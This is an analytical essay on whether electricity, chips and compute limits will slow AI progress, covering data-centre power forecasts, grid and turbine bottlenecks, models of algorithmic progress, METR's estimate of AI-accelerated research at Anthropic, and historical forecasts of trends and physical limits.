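These forecasts can't all be right. The American figure for 2030 is two-thirds of the IEA's figure for the whole world. It also implies that US data centres will add 457 TWh of demand in six years, while the IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* forecasts that the entire country, across all uses, will add a little over 420 TWh in five. Smith and colleagues start from the chips that analysts expect companies to install, and assume that all the world's custom AI chips go to America. They leave out limits on the grid, so their forecast is best read as the electricity developers would use if they could get it. The IEA allows for bottlenecks, and thinks they make faster growth before 2030 less likely.

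For AI alone, the difference is larger. Gartner puts the electricity use of AI servers at 95 TWh in 2025 and 175 in 2026. That is growth of 84%, close to the 1.8× a year in gigawatts that chip sales imply. The IEA expects AI-focused data centres to triple their consumption between 2025 and 2030, which is only 1.25× a year. If chips keep doing 40% more computation per watt each year, the computing power of those data centres would grow by

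1.25 × 1.4 ≈ 1.75× a year

whereas the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. Anyone who accepts the IEA's forecast has therefore already accepted a sharp slowdown in compute.

The largest single site in July 2026 probably draws around one gigawatt. Its computing power is equivalent to 1.1 million H100s, which would draw about 1.9 gigawatts with cooling, but newer chips do roughly twice as much computation per watt. Bengio and colleagues expect the largest training runs of 2030 to need 4–16 gigawatts, which is 5–22% of the average power that Smith and colleagues forecast for all US data centres that year.

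### One site in chips and dollars

OpenAI's Abilene site is planned for 1.2 gigawatts. Cooling and electrical losses add 20–30% to what the servers themselves draw, according to Patel, so about 0.96 gigawatts reaches the servers. A rack of 72 Nvidia chips draws 120–140 kilowatts. The site can therefore hold

960,000 kW ÷ 130 kW × 72 ≈ 530,000 chips

which is slightly more than the 400,000–500,000 that Nesov expected there in 2026.

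For the electricity bill, Patel says that running an H100 costs $1.40 an hour in total, and that doubling the price of power would add about ten cents. An H100 needs 1.7 kilowatts including cooling, so he is assuming a price of about six cents per kilowatt-hour. At full power all year, Abilene would pay

1.2 million kW × 8,760 hours × $0.06 ≈ $630 million

The chips cost eight to ten times as much per year as the electricity. An H100 sold for about $30,000 in 2023, and Patel says Nvidia raises its price by 50–100% with each generation. At $45,000–60,000 each, 530,000 newer chips cost $24–32 billion, or $5–6 billion a year over a five-year life.

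A month's delay at Abilene loses more revenue than the site spends on electricity in a year. Renting a gigawatt of AI capacity costs $10–13 billion a year, by the figures in Patel's interview, so Abilene's capacity is worth $0.8–1 billion a month. Paying double for power for five years would add $3.2 billion, which the site would earn back by opening three or four months earlier. This somewhat overstates the loss, because a chip that starts late can also run later, though by then it will be competing with much better chips.

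Developers can therefore afford power plants that no ordinary utility would buy. The most efficient gas plants cost about $1,500 per kilowatt, and Patel thinks data centres could pay $3,500. For Abilene, the difference comes to $2.4 billion, about 5% of the cost of the whole site. The cost of electricity won't stop anyone from building, so power will limit AI only if money can't speed up some step in supplying it enough.

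### What holds up a site

A data centre can be running in two to three years, but the energy system around it takes longer to plan and build, according to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*. The developer first asks the utility for a connection. The utility then checks whether its lines and power stations could handle the extra load at the hour of highest demand each year, and the application waits in a queue.

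Data centres will use less power than the queue implies, because developers ask for a large connection at the start and fill the building gradually. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centres use only about half of their connection capacity on average. Their forecast for 2030 works out to an average draw of 74 gigawatts, which would need 148 gigawatts of connections. Some of the apparent shortage is therefore capacity that utilities have reserved but nobody is using.

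If the local grid is too weak to supply a site, the utility has to add transmission lines, as well as transformers to convert the lines' voltage to one the site can use. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) charts the waits for transmission lines, transformers, grid connections and gas turbines on a scale that runs to six years.

Only GE Vernova, Mitsubishi and Siemens make large combined-cycle gas turbines, which generate power and use their exhaust heat to drive a second, steam-powered turbine. Together they could make about 60 gigawatts' worth a year for all customers worldwide, according to an estimate quoted in Patel's interview. The IEA reports that orders rose by 70% in 2025. Patel says part of Google's capital spending in 2026 goes on deposits for turbines it will receive in 2028 and 2029.

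Permits and local opposition are harder to predict. The Week's *Data centers* (2026), a digest of reports from October, describes how regulators in New Mexico blocked a gas pipeline meant for Project Jupiter, a data centre for Oracle. Oracle then issued a force majeure notice, invoking a contract clause for events outside a company's control, to protect itself if the project is late or cancelled. Google stopped work on two data centres in Finland after local protests led to an environmental review, and permitting delays have put a Microsoft project in Michigan in doubt.

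The remaining obstacle is labour. Abilene had about 5,000 workers at its peak. At that rate, building 100 gigawatts at once would take more than 400,000 people, and the United States has roughly 800,000 electricians. Patel, who is otherwise optimistic about power, calls labour a "humongous constraint" and expects electricians' wages to double or triple again. He thinks the main remedy will be assembling more of the data centre in Asian factories. Workers would receive a whole row of servers with its power, cooling and network already connected, instead of wiring each rack on site.

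### Ways round the grid

A developer who can't get a grid connection can generate power on site, or "behind the meter". The research firm Cleanview found that a third of planned US data centres are meant to do this, mostly with gas, according to E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*. Not all of them need the scarce combined-cycle turbines. Patel lists as alternatives turbines adapted from aircraft engines, the piston engines used in trucks and ships, fuel cells, and solar panels with batteries. He counts 16 makers of gas generating equipment, with hundreds of gigawatts of orders for data centres, and expects about half of the capacity added near the end of the decade to be behind the meter.

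The IEA is much more cautious, expecting only 15–27 gigawatts of on-site gas to be powering data centres by 2030. Without a grid to back it up, an isolated site needs spare generators in case one breaks, and it must cope with servers whose load can swing by more than half of their rated capacity within a second. The IEA calculates that such a site therefore needs 30–70% more generating capacity than its demand. For Abilene that means 1.6–2 gigawatts, which at $3,500 per kilowatt would cost $5.5–7 billion. This is still affordable, but it increases demand for equipment that is already scarce. Only about a fifth of the US projects the IEA tracks by satellite had begun clearing land or building.

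Ordering an engine does not guarantee a working power station, and Patel's hundreds of gigawatts probably include many projects that will never open. The IEA's range looks more realistic for plants in operation by 2030. If a third of the 60 gigawatts that SemiAnalysis found under construction in October had its own power supply, the total would be 20 gigawatts. But the IEA's range could be too low if developers place orders in 2027 and 2028 for engines that can be made quickly.

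Batteries and flexible demand could free up more power than new plants would add, because the grid has a lot of capacity that it rarely uses. Smith and colleagues estimate that the United States used about 4,100 TWh in 2024, an average of less than 470 gigawatts, from a grid that can generate around 1,000. Utilities keep the rest for the hottest afternoons, for repairs, and for hours without sun or wind. Patel argues that if batteries and rarely used gas plants covered the peaks, data centres could use another 20% of the grid's capacity, or 200 gigawatts.

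A data centre can also agree to reduce its own demand at those times. The IEA recommends that grid operators offer faster connections to customers who agree to do this. If Abilene had to shut down for 100 hours a year, it would lose 1.1% of its computing time, worth about $110–140 million. A developer would accept that loss to open a year sooner. But Patel concedes that the regulation is difficult, and spare capacity in one region is of little use to a site in another if the lines between them are full.

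Training can be spread across several sites too. A run of 4–16 gigawatts would need as much power as three to 13 sites the size of Abilene, more than any one place is likely to supply soon. Developers can put a full copy of the model at each site. Each site processes its share of a batch of data, calculates changes to the model's weights, and exchanges them with the other sites before the next batch.

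If a model with two trillion weights is trained at two sites, and the change to each weight takes two bytes, each site must send 32 trillion bits per batch. Over a link that carries 10 trillion bits a second, this takes 3.2 seconds. If a batch takes 30 seconds to process, waiting for the exchange slows training by about a tenth. Reinforcement learning needs less communication, because sites can generate attempts at problems separately and only occasionally need the latest weights. Splitting a run across sites avoids the limits of a local grid, but it doesn't relieve a national shortage of electricity.

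### The warnings of 2026

In June Gartner said that power was already constraining AI capacity and that grid supply would be "insufficient" for future data-centre construction. But it also raised its estimate of power consumption in 2030 by more than a fifth, and advised data-centre managers to secure grid access early. By October such warnings were more common. Liu (2026), in *AI infrastructure faces four hurdles*, reports that research firms at a chip-industry forum said investment in US data centres was still accelerating but that power, slow construction, immature technology and a lack of funding could slow expansion. Bengio and colleagues had already named energy as one of the bottlenecks that might make AI progress slow or plateau by 2030.

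The most quotable figure came in November. Data centres' demand for power is growing 19% a year while the grid grows 2%, according to the insurance broker Howden, whose findings Arshad (2026), in *A ‘mismatch in timing’*, reports. The comparison is less alarming than it looks, because the two percentages apply to very different totals. When data centres use 4.7% of US electricity, growth of 19% raises total demand by

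0.19 × 4.7% ≈ 0.9%

which is less than half of the grid's growth. But the same 19% takes more of the grid every year. Once data centres reach about 10.5% of demand, their growth alone would use up the full 2%, leaving nothing for electric cars, heating or new factories. On Smith and colleagues' forecast, that happens around 2029. It would happen sooner in some places. Data centres could use more than 20% of the electricity in at least seven states by 2030, including Arizona, Nevada and Oregon, according to a study that E&E News describes.

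Patel replies that generators are much simpler to make than chips, that many kinds of company can make them, and that AI companies will pay whatever is necessary. He is right that they will pay, and the variety of equipment makes an absolute limit on generation unlikely. He is less convincing on how quickly the equipment can be connected. Project Jupiter, in New Mexico, had found a way to avoid relying on the grid, but regulators stopped it anyway. In March, Patel had named New Mexico as one of the states where developers could manage the red tape.

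Gartner expects the world's data centres to need 290 gigawatts in 2030, up from 132 in 2026. At a steady growth rate, they would add about 50 gigawatts in 2030, a quarter of the 200 gigawatts of chips that Patel thinks the world's EUV tools could produce. If the world can power no more than Gartner forecasts, electricity will become the binding constraint well before lithography does.

### How much capacity opened on time

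Nobody seems to have published a count of how much of the data-centre capacity promised for 2026 opened on schedule. The closest figure is a Goldman Sachs estimate, quoted in The Week, that only half of planned capacity may be built in the near term. But first-time developers are behind almost half of the US pipeline, and some of their proposals were never likely to go ahead, so the estimate doesn't mean that OpenAI or Google will get only half of what they expect.

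In March Patel said that established companies were late too, with delays to some data centres at Oracle, CoreWeave, Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Even so, the IEA's satellite tracking shows that the total capacity of data centres designed specifically for AI more than tripled in 18 months, a growth rate of about 2.1× a year.

Late construction matters less when the total is growing this quickly. Suppose that only half of the capacity due by some date is ready, and that capacity keeps growing 1.8× a year. It will reach the planned level after

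ln 2 ÷ ln 1.8 ≈ 1.2 years

or 14 months. The delay becomes much longer if the obstacles also reduce the growth rate. At 1.25× a year, the rate the IEA expects for AI's electricity use, catching up would take more than three years.

### Signs that power has become the limit

If power were the binding constraint, finished chips would pile up. In a Bloomberg article summarized by The Week, Chris Bryant warns that AI companies could end up with too many chips and too few places to run them. But some chips are always idle because installation takes time. According to Patel, some cloud companies take six months to install new chips, and about 15% of Nvidia's Blackwell chips have to be removed after installation to be reseated or repaired. If installation takes three months on average, a quarter of a year's output will be waiting at any time. A power shortage would therefore show up as a stock of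 uninstalled chips that grows faster than sales.

Prices should give an earlier warning. A shortage of powered sites would raise the rent on chips already running but lower the price of new ones, because buyers couldn't plug them in. A shortage of chips would raise both prices. In early 2026 the evidence suggested a chip shortage. Memory prices had about tripled, and AI companies were renting three-year-old H100s for as much as $2.40 an hour. Analysts at the market research firm IDC also told Smith and colleagues that the supply of processor dies was limiting the market.

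The usual electricity statistics would be slow to show a change. Smith and colleagues calculate consumption from the number of chips shipped, so their model counts a chip in a warehouse as if it were running. Meter readings from the largest sites would be much better evidence. If chip sales, measured in gigawatts, kept growing at 1.8× a year while metered consumption grew at half that pace, some of the chips sold would be waiting for power.

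## Whether capability growth slows when compute growth slows

Limits on chips, power and money suggest that the compute available for AI will grow more slowly from around the end of the decade. This delays transformative AI only if capability growth slows too. If researchers can keep improving AI with nearly the same stock of chips, especially with AI doing much of the research, a forecaster could correctly predict the supply of chips and power and still expect transformative AI many years later than it arrives.

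### From compute growth to time horizons

The most explicit argument that the two slow together comes from Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. Their model starts by assuming that the time horizon *Y* depends on effective compute:

*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

Here *C* is training compute, *A* is the multiplier from better algorithms, and *F* can be any smooth function. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, so *A* grows at a rate that depends on experimental compute, *E*:

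d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

The exponent λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. Dividing both sides by *A* gives

growth rate of *A* ∝ *E*^λ ÷ *A*^β

If *E* stayed fixed, every improvement in *A* would make the next one slower. Steady exponential progress therefore requires *E*^λ to grow as fast as *A*^β, which means

growth rate of *A* = (λ/β) × growth rate of *E*

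For OpenAI, Whitfill and his co-authors use an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β, so doubling the efficiency of algorithms takes slightly more than a doubling of experimental compute. If training and experiments keep constant shares of a company's research compute, both grow at the same rate *g*, and

growth rate of *Y* = ε × (1 + λ/β) × *g*

where ε is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1%. They estimate ε at 0.454, and 0.454 × 1.95 is about 0.89. A company's time horizon should therefore grow almost as fast as its research compute, and OpenAI's did from 2018 to 2025.

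A horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3× a year. If research compute had also been growing 3.3× a year and slowed to 1.8×, roughly the square root of 3.3, its exponential growth rate would halve and the horizon's doubling time would rise from seven months to 14. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon in February 2026, AI would then reach month-long tasks in summer 2030 instead of spring 2028.

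In this model, a slowdown in compute growth causes about twice the delay it would if algorithmic progress were independent of compute. If algorithms keep improving 3× a year, a fall in compute growth from 5× to 2.5× a year delays a thousandfold increase in effective compute by nearly a year. In the model, algorithmic progress also slows, to about 1.9× a year, and the delay is nearly two years.

### A test on two families of models

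If horizons and compute have both grown at constant rates, then ε must be constant, meaning that each doubling of training compute multiplies the horizon by a fixed factor. Within a family of models that share an algorithm and differ only in compute, the logarithm of the horizon should then rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, and the slope should be the same in every family.

Whitfill and colleagues checked this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, which both come in several sizes. They inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks and measured Llama's directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. They then fitted one slope to all 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each combination of family and benchmark. The single slope explained most of the remaining variation (*R*² = 0.906).

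The largest models fell somewhat below the line. Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the largest version had less data than was ideal for its size. When the researchers replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount needed to predict text equally well, the *R*² rose to 0.949.

Some curvature remained, and a curve with diminishing returns to compute fitted slightly better (0.972). On that curve, a compute slowdown delays week-long tasks by seven years instead of two. Measuring tasks by how long they take humans could also bend the line. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, so a slope measured in that range would exaggerate how much extra compute lengthens a horizon of several hours.

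The test covers only the less controversial half of the model. AI models within a family share an algorithm, so they can't show whether finding better algorithms requires compute. The best evidence that it does comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. Capabilities improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute, but that need not contradict the model, because a company can expand its experiments without making its largest training run bigger. In one version of their forecast, Whitfill and his co-authors assume that training takes only a tenth of research compute.

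### The delay that OpenAI's own plans implied

To produce dates, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projection of its own compute spending to 2030, which *The Information* reported in September 2025. They assumed that computation per dollar would keep improving at its past rate, and that compute would keep growing after 2030 at the rate of the projection's last year. Under these assumptions, compute growth stays close to its past rate until about 2028 and then slows.

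With that slowdown, AI would complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, one-month tasks would come seven years later than on the old trend. If the growth rate halves, progress that would have taken one year takes two. Harder milestones are therefore delayed longer, because more of the growth they need happens after the slowdown begins.

OpenAI's compute spending hasn't slowed since, and was set to triple in 2026. This is consistent with the forecast, which was for fast growth until about 2028.

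Time horizons are more of a problem for the model, because they have grown faster than it can easily explain. Before the paper appeared, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. METR's later fit for the period since 2023 gave 129 days, or growth of 7.1× a year.

If OpenAI's spending tripled and each dollar bought 1.4× as much computation, its compute grew 4.2× in a year. Anthropic's spending was growing 4× a year, which implies compute growth of 5.6×. At the ratio of 0.89, the predicted horizon growth is 3.6× for OpenAI and 4.6× for Anthropic. Measured growth was faster, partly because of the new tasks METR added, and the spending figures include the cost of serving customers. The comparison suggests that something besides compute sped up progress, but it can't show whether AI's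 help with research was the cause.

### More researchers on the same chips

In the model, algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute but not on the number of researchers, so adding even a million AI researchers would not speed it up. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes a software intelligence explosion, and that their forecasts hold only until one begins.

In an appendix they add research labour, *L*, by replacing *E* with

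*E*^(1−α) × *L*^α

This is a Cobb–Douglas function, in which more of one input can always make up for less of the other. With α set to 0.67 for OpenAI, whose staff had grown 1.6× a year, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

The added researchers change the result little because they are human. With the same parameters, research labour growing 5.5× a year would fully compensate for a fall in compute growth from 3.3× to 1.8×. No company can hire that fast, but AI might supply the labour. MacAskill estimates that the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of people. The labour would have to keep growing at 5.5× a year, so a single jump in productivity wouldn't be enough. AI systems doing research also run on chips, so part of the growth in their labour would slow with compute.

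A Cobb–Douglas function may also overstate how well extra labour can make up for scarce compute. O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, argues that a team working several times faster can write code and fix failed runs in hours instead of days, but still needs cluster time, power and clean data to test its ideas. Faster researchers then spend more of their time waiting for chips. Better researchers can get more from each experiment by choosing more promising ideas and catching errors before a run starts, but they still need experiments.

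Economists describe such cases with a function that allows for different degrees of substitution:

research effort = (½ *E*^ρ + ½ *L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

As ρ approaches zero, this becomes a Cobb–Douglas function with equal weights. The further ρ falls below zero, the less easily labour can replace compute. The table starts with both inputs at 1 and increases only labour.

| Substitution | Research effort with 10× the labour | With 100× | With unlimited labour |
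|---|---|---|---|
| Cobb–Douglas (ρ = 0) | 3.2× | 10× | no limit |
| ρ = −0.2 | 2.8× | 6.0× | 32× |
| ρ = −0.5 | 2.3× | 3.3× | 4× |
| ρ = −1 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |

The assumptions give fairly similar results while AI multiplies research labour by ten or less, but very different results once it multiplies labour by a hundred or more, when a software explosion would be under way. The small speed-ups observed today are therefore weak evidence about where the speed-up will stop.

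### How much AI speeds up research now

Until late 2026, most estimates of the speed-up came from surveys and informed guesses. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that participants thought AI tools had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4–2× and put the increase in speed at 3×. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, possibly because they knew of studies in which people overestimated how much AI helped them.

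Anthropic reported that its Mythos model made employees four times as productive. Greenblatt guessed in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that the true speed-up of research labour was about 1.55×. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a figure of 1.6× for engineering and estimates that this speed-up makes overall AI progress only about 1.15× faster.

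Some evidence suggested a higher estimate. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, but if each line of code was worth as much as before, every standard economic model Kwa (2026) tried implied that researchers were more than twice as productive. Other METR staff disagree with his assumptions.

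In November the debate shifted from individual productivity to a whole company's progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR's staff worked on it for 11 weeks and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

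Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index measures progress by combining many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has grown 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that the pace of progress had doubled, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3× or 3×.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the current acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

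The estimate is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1× to 2.9×, and including models from all developers gives 1.4×. METR says this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. The index also consists largely of tasks with clear answers, the kind on which AI has improved most.

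Outsiders can't check the most important evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found informative, including its analysis of particular bottlenecks. Anthropic's public statements have been more cautious than its private ones. In August it said publicly that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2 and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.

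### From faster progress to research labour

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling the pace of progress would require AI to increase research labour by much more than a factor of two. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, all the extra progress has to come from algorithms. Cotra estimates that algorithms must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace, and widens this range to 2–3 because of uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it. If compute grows 5× a year and algorithms have been improving 3× a year, algorithms would have to improve about 3.5 times as fast.

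Research requires experiments as well as labour. Cotra uses a Cobb–Douglas function that gives the two equal weight, so labour must rise by the square of the speed-up in algorithmic progress, which means a 2–3× speed-up requires 4–9× the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises her estimate of the labour needed today to around 10×. Anthropic's staff informally report 12×.

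The match between 10× and 12× is less impressive than it looks. With Whitfill et al.'s weight of 0.67 on labour, making algorithmic progress 2–3× faster takes only 2.8–5.2× the labour. If overall acceleration is 1.4×, the figure for all developers, algorithms would have to improve only about twice as fast. Greenblatt's guess of 1.55× was only about half a year old. Either AI's usefulness in research rose extremely quickly over the summer, or the estimates measure different things.

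METR's finding is still hard to reconcile with a model in which only compute drives algorithmic progress. In that model, if training compute stays on its old trend, a lasting doubling of the pace requires experimental compute to grow about 38× a year instead of 3.3×. No company can buy chips that fast. But Anthropic could have produced a temporary burst by moving chips from other work to experiments, and the published conclusion rules out training compute as the explanation, not experimental compute.

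Davidson (2026) gives Forethought's answer to the compute bottleneck argument in *Updates from METR report*. He thinks the assessment counts against the most extreme version of the argument, in which extra labour hardly helps unless compute also grows faster. This version roughly matches the table's ρ = −1 row, because research effort there can never more than double.

However, Davidson thinks it more plausible that compute will eventually cap the speed-up at several times today's pace, and the assessment doesn't test that. It also doesn't test whether the best new algorithms appear only when researchers can train at larger scales. He therefore changed his view of compute bottlenecks only slightly and still thinks an intelligence explosion "is far from inevitable," but he became much more confident that better AI greatly increases the supply of research labour.

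### The November forecast

The AI Futures Project reacted more strongly. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the group combines METR's doubling with its guess of 80% and concludes that AI alone is making progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave this less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

All of the group's forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this milestone roughly as the point when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They also give a 35–65% chance that before 2028 AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks, including every white-collar job.

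They reached the 2027 date in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Keep only the runs of their earlier model that match a 1.7× speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each index point on research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for the share of research tasks AI has automated | late 2027 |
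| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | mid-2028 |

These results agree closely, but they aren't independent. Most rely on Anthropic's data or METR's assessment of the company, so an error in the estimated speed-up would affect several at once. The earliest date comes from runs that were very unlikely under the original model, and it moves later when Lifland and colleagues also require the runs to match a speed-up of only 1.2× in May. They published quickly and warn that the modelling may contain errors, though they doubt any would change the main conclusions.

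The group no longer relies mainly on time horizons. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear how long a horizon would show that AI could replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would. They preferred to extrapolate from estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) expected slower growth in training compute and human labour to slow AI progress, leaving aside AI's own contribution to research. But if superhuman AI researchers arrive in 2027, they will come before the slowdown in compute growth that OpenAI's projection put at around 2028. Compute would then affect how far AI could improve itself more than when that process began.

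Current models haven't reached that point. In September, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up on tasks whose answers a computer can check, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

### Measuring the response to less compute

Faster progress alone can't settle whether AI research will sustain itself. Burtsev compares AI's help with research and the growing difficulty of progress in a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease:

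*R* = χ × *a* ÷ σ

Here *a* measures the help, σ the growing difficulty, and χ the fraction of the gain in research productivity that survives testing and reaches the next model. Progress is self-reinforcing when *R* is above 1. Buying more chips can speed up progress without changing *R*, so capabilities can rise steeply even when *R* is below 1.

Even when *R* is above 1, the time needed to develop each new AI model limits how fast the gains can compound. In Burtsev's model, the maximum growth rate is ln *R* divided by that development time. If *R* were 1.5 and development took six months, an extra gain in capability would take at least ten months to double.

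The most direct test would compare the growth of experimental compute with the rate of algorithmic progress as AI takes over more research. Under the model without labour, if growth in experimental compute slowed from 3.3× to 1.8× a year, algorithmic progress would eventually fall from its estimated 3.5× a year to about 1.9×. Those who expect a software explosion predict that algorithmic progress would hold steady or rise. Laboratories already have the data for this comparison but would have to publish experimental compute separately from training compute.

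An experiment could answer this question before compute growth slows. A laboratory could randomly assign some research teams half their usual compute while leaving their staff and AI assistance unchanged. If AI has already multiplied labour by ten, then under the functions in the substitution table, halving compute would reduce research effort by 29% under Cobb–Douglas, 35% when ρ is −0.2, 42% when it is −0.5 and 48% when it is −1. The laboratory would need many teams to distinguish neighbouring values of ρ, and would have to repeat the experiment as AI improved. It would also need to test the teams' discoveries in large training runs, because small experiments could miss algorithms that work only at scale.

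## How past forecasts of limits and of trends turned out

Until a laboratory runs such an experiment, past forecasts give some idea of how far to trust arguments from physical limits and arguments from extrapolated trends. For decades, some people have predicted that exponential trends would end while others have predicted that they would continue, and both groups have been wrong by factors of ten or more.

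### Trends that outran the forecasts

The most famous mistakes are the IEA's forecasts for solar power. In the main scenarios of its annual *World Energy Outlook*, the IEA repeatedly projected that solar construction would level off or shrink. Its forecasts of data-centre electricity use are also among the more cautious.

| IEA outlook | What it projected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 18 gigawatts installed in total by 2020 | over 700 gigawatts |
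| 2002–2010 | 1–5 gigawatts added in 2015 | 50 gigawatts |
| 2018 | yearly additions falling to 90 gigawatts by 2035 | about 600 gigawatts added in 2024 alone |

Energy Bulletin later reported the projection from 2000, and pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) gives the one from 2018. The figures for 2015 come from Unearthed's *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017). Unearthed is a news site run by Greenpeace, which campaigns for renewable energy.

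According to *A quick investigation of solar PV projections in the International Energy Agency’s World Energy Outlook*, the IEA raised the starting point of its solar projection every year to match the latest installations, but kept projecting that installations would stay flat from then on. Its 2010 figure for 2015 was too low by a factor of ten, which means the ratio of outcome to projection grew by almost 60% a year on average.

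The IEA replies that these scenarios show where existing policies would lead and are not forecasts. That is fair for subsidies, which can expire. But the scenarios also missed a feedback loop, in which building more panels lowered their price and lower prices led people to build more. The agency's explicit forecasts have been too low as well. Carbon Brief's *'Exceptional new normal'* (2021) found that the IEA had raised its forecast for 2021 wind and solar growth by nearly 40% within a year, partly because the pandemic did less damage than the agency had expected.

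UN demographers made a similar mistake about falling birth rates. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander shows that successive UN projections had the decline slowing soon, while the actual rate kept falling at the same pace. South Korea's rate was about 1.2 children per woman in 2015, and the UN's central projection was a slow recovery, but the rate fell to 0.72 in 2023 before rising slightly. The UN was right that the fall would end, since a birth rate can't go below zero, but it had little basis for saying when.

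Moore's law has continued past many predictions of its end. In 1965, Gordon Moore wrote that the number of components on a chip would double every year for at least ten years. It roughly did, and in 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years.

Some of those predictions rested on careful physics. In 1972 Bruce Hoeneisen and Carver Mead, at Caltech, calculated how small a transistor could be before its insulating layer broke down, and concluded that a square centimetre of silicon could hold at most 10 to 100 million transistors. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, has about 6.6 billion per square centimetre. Engineers had changed the insulating material, the voltage and the shape of the transistor, so the old calculation no longer applied.

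Other people who announce the end of Moore's law mean something different from the number of transistors on a chip. When Jensen Huang called it dead in 2022, he meant that the performance available for the same money no longer doubled every year and a half. That can be true while transistor counts keep rising, so an announcement can't be checked unless it specifies the quantity.

### Limits that held

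A processor's clock speed is the number of steps it takes each second. It rose exponentially through the 1980s and 1990s, and in 2001 the chip industry's shared roadmap projected about 11.5 gigahertz (billions of steps a second) for 2010. Intel's Pentium 4 reached 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, and Intel cancelled the 4-gigahertz version the same year. More than two decades later, the fastest desktop processors reach about 6 gigahertz, and only in short bursts.

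The cause was heat. A chip's power consumption, nearly all of which becomes heat, is roughly proportional to

*N* × *C* × *V*² × *f*

where *N* is the number of transistors, *C* the electric charge each one needs per volt, *V* the voltage and *f* the clock speed. Each new manufacturing process made transistors about 0.7 times as long and wide, so twice as many fitted in the same area. *C* and *V* also fell to 0.7 of their old values, and the clock could run 1/0.7, or 1.4, times as fast. The power used by a given area of chip therefore changed by a factor of

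2 × 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4 ≈ 1

so engineers got the extra speed without extra heat. This is called Dennard scaling, after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard.

It depended on the voltage falling each time, and in the early 2000s that became impractical. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is off, and the leakage grows about tenfold for every tenth of a volt taken off the voltage at which it switches on. With *V* fixed, the same calculation gives

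2 × 0.7 × 1.4 ≈ 2

so the heat would double with every generation. Pat Gelsinger, a senior Intel engineer, had warned in 2001 that on existing trends processors would produce as much heat per unit of area as a nuclear reactor by about 2005. Chipmakers avoided this by giving up faster clocks and putting several processors on each chip instead. Clock speed hit its limit almost exactly on schedule, but computing power kept growing.

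The airspeed record also stopped rising, though less because of physics. An American SR-71 spy plane set it in 1976, at about 3,530 km/h, or 3.3 times the speed of sound. Air piling up against a fast aircraft heats it to a temperature of roughly

*T* × (1 + 0.2 *M*²)

where *T* is the temperature of the surrounding air in kelvin and *M* the speed as a multiple of the speed of sound. At high altitude *T* is about 217 kelvin (−56°C). Concorde, flying at twice the speed of sound, faced about 117°C, which its aluminium could stand. The SR-71 faced more than 400°C and needed a titanium body.

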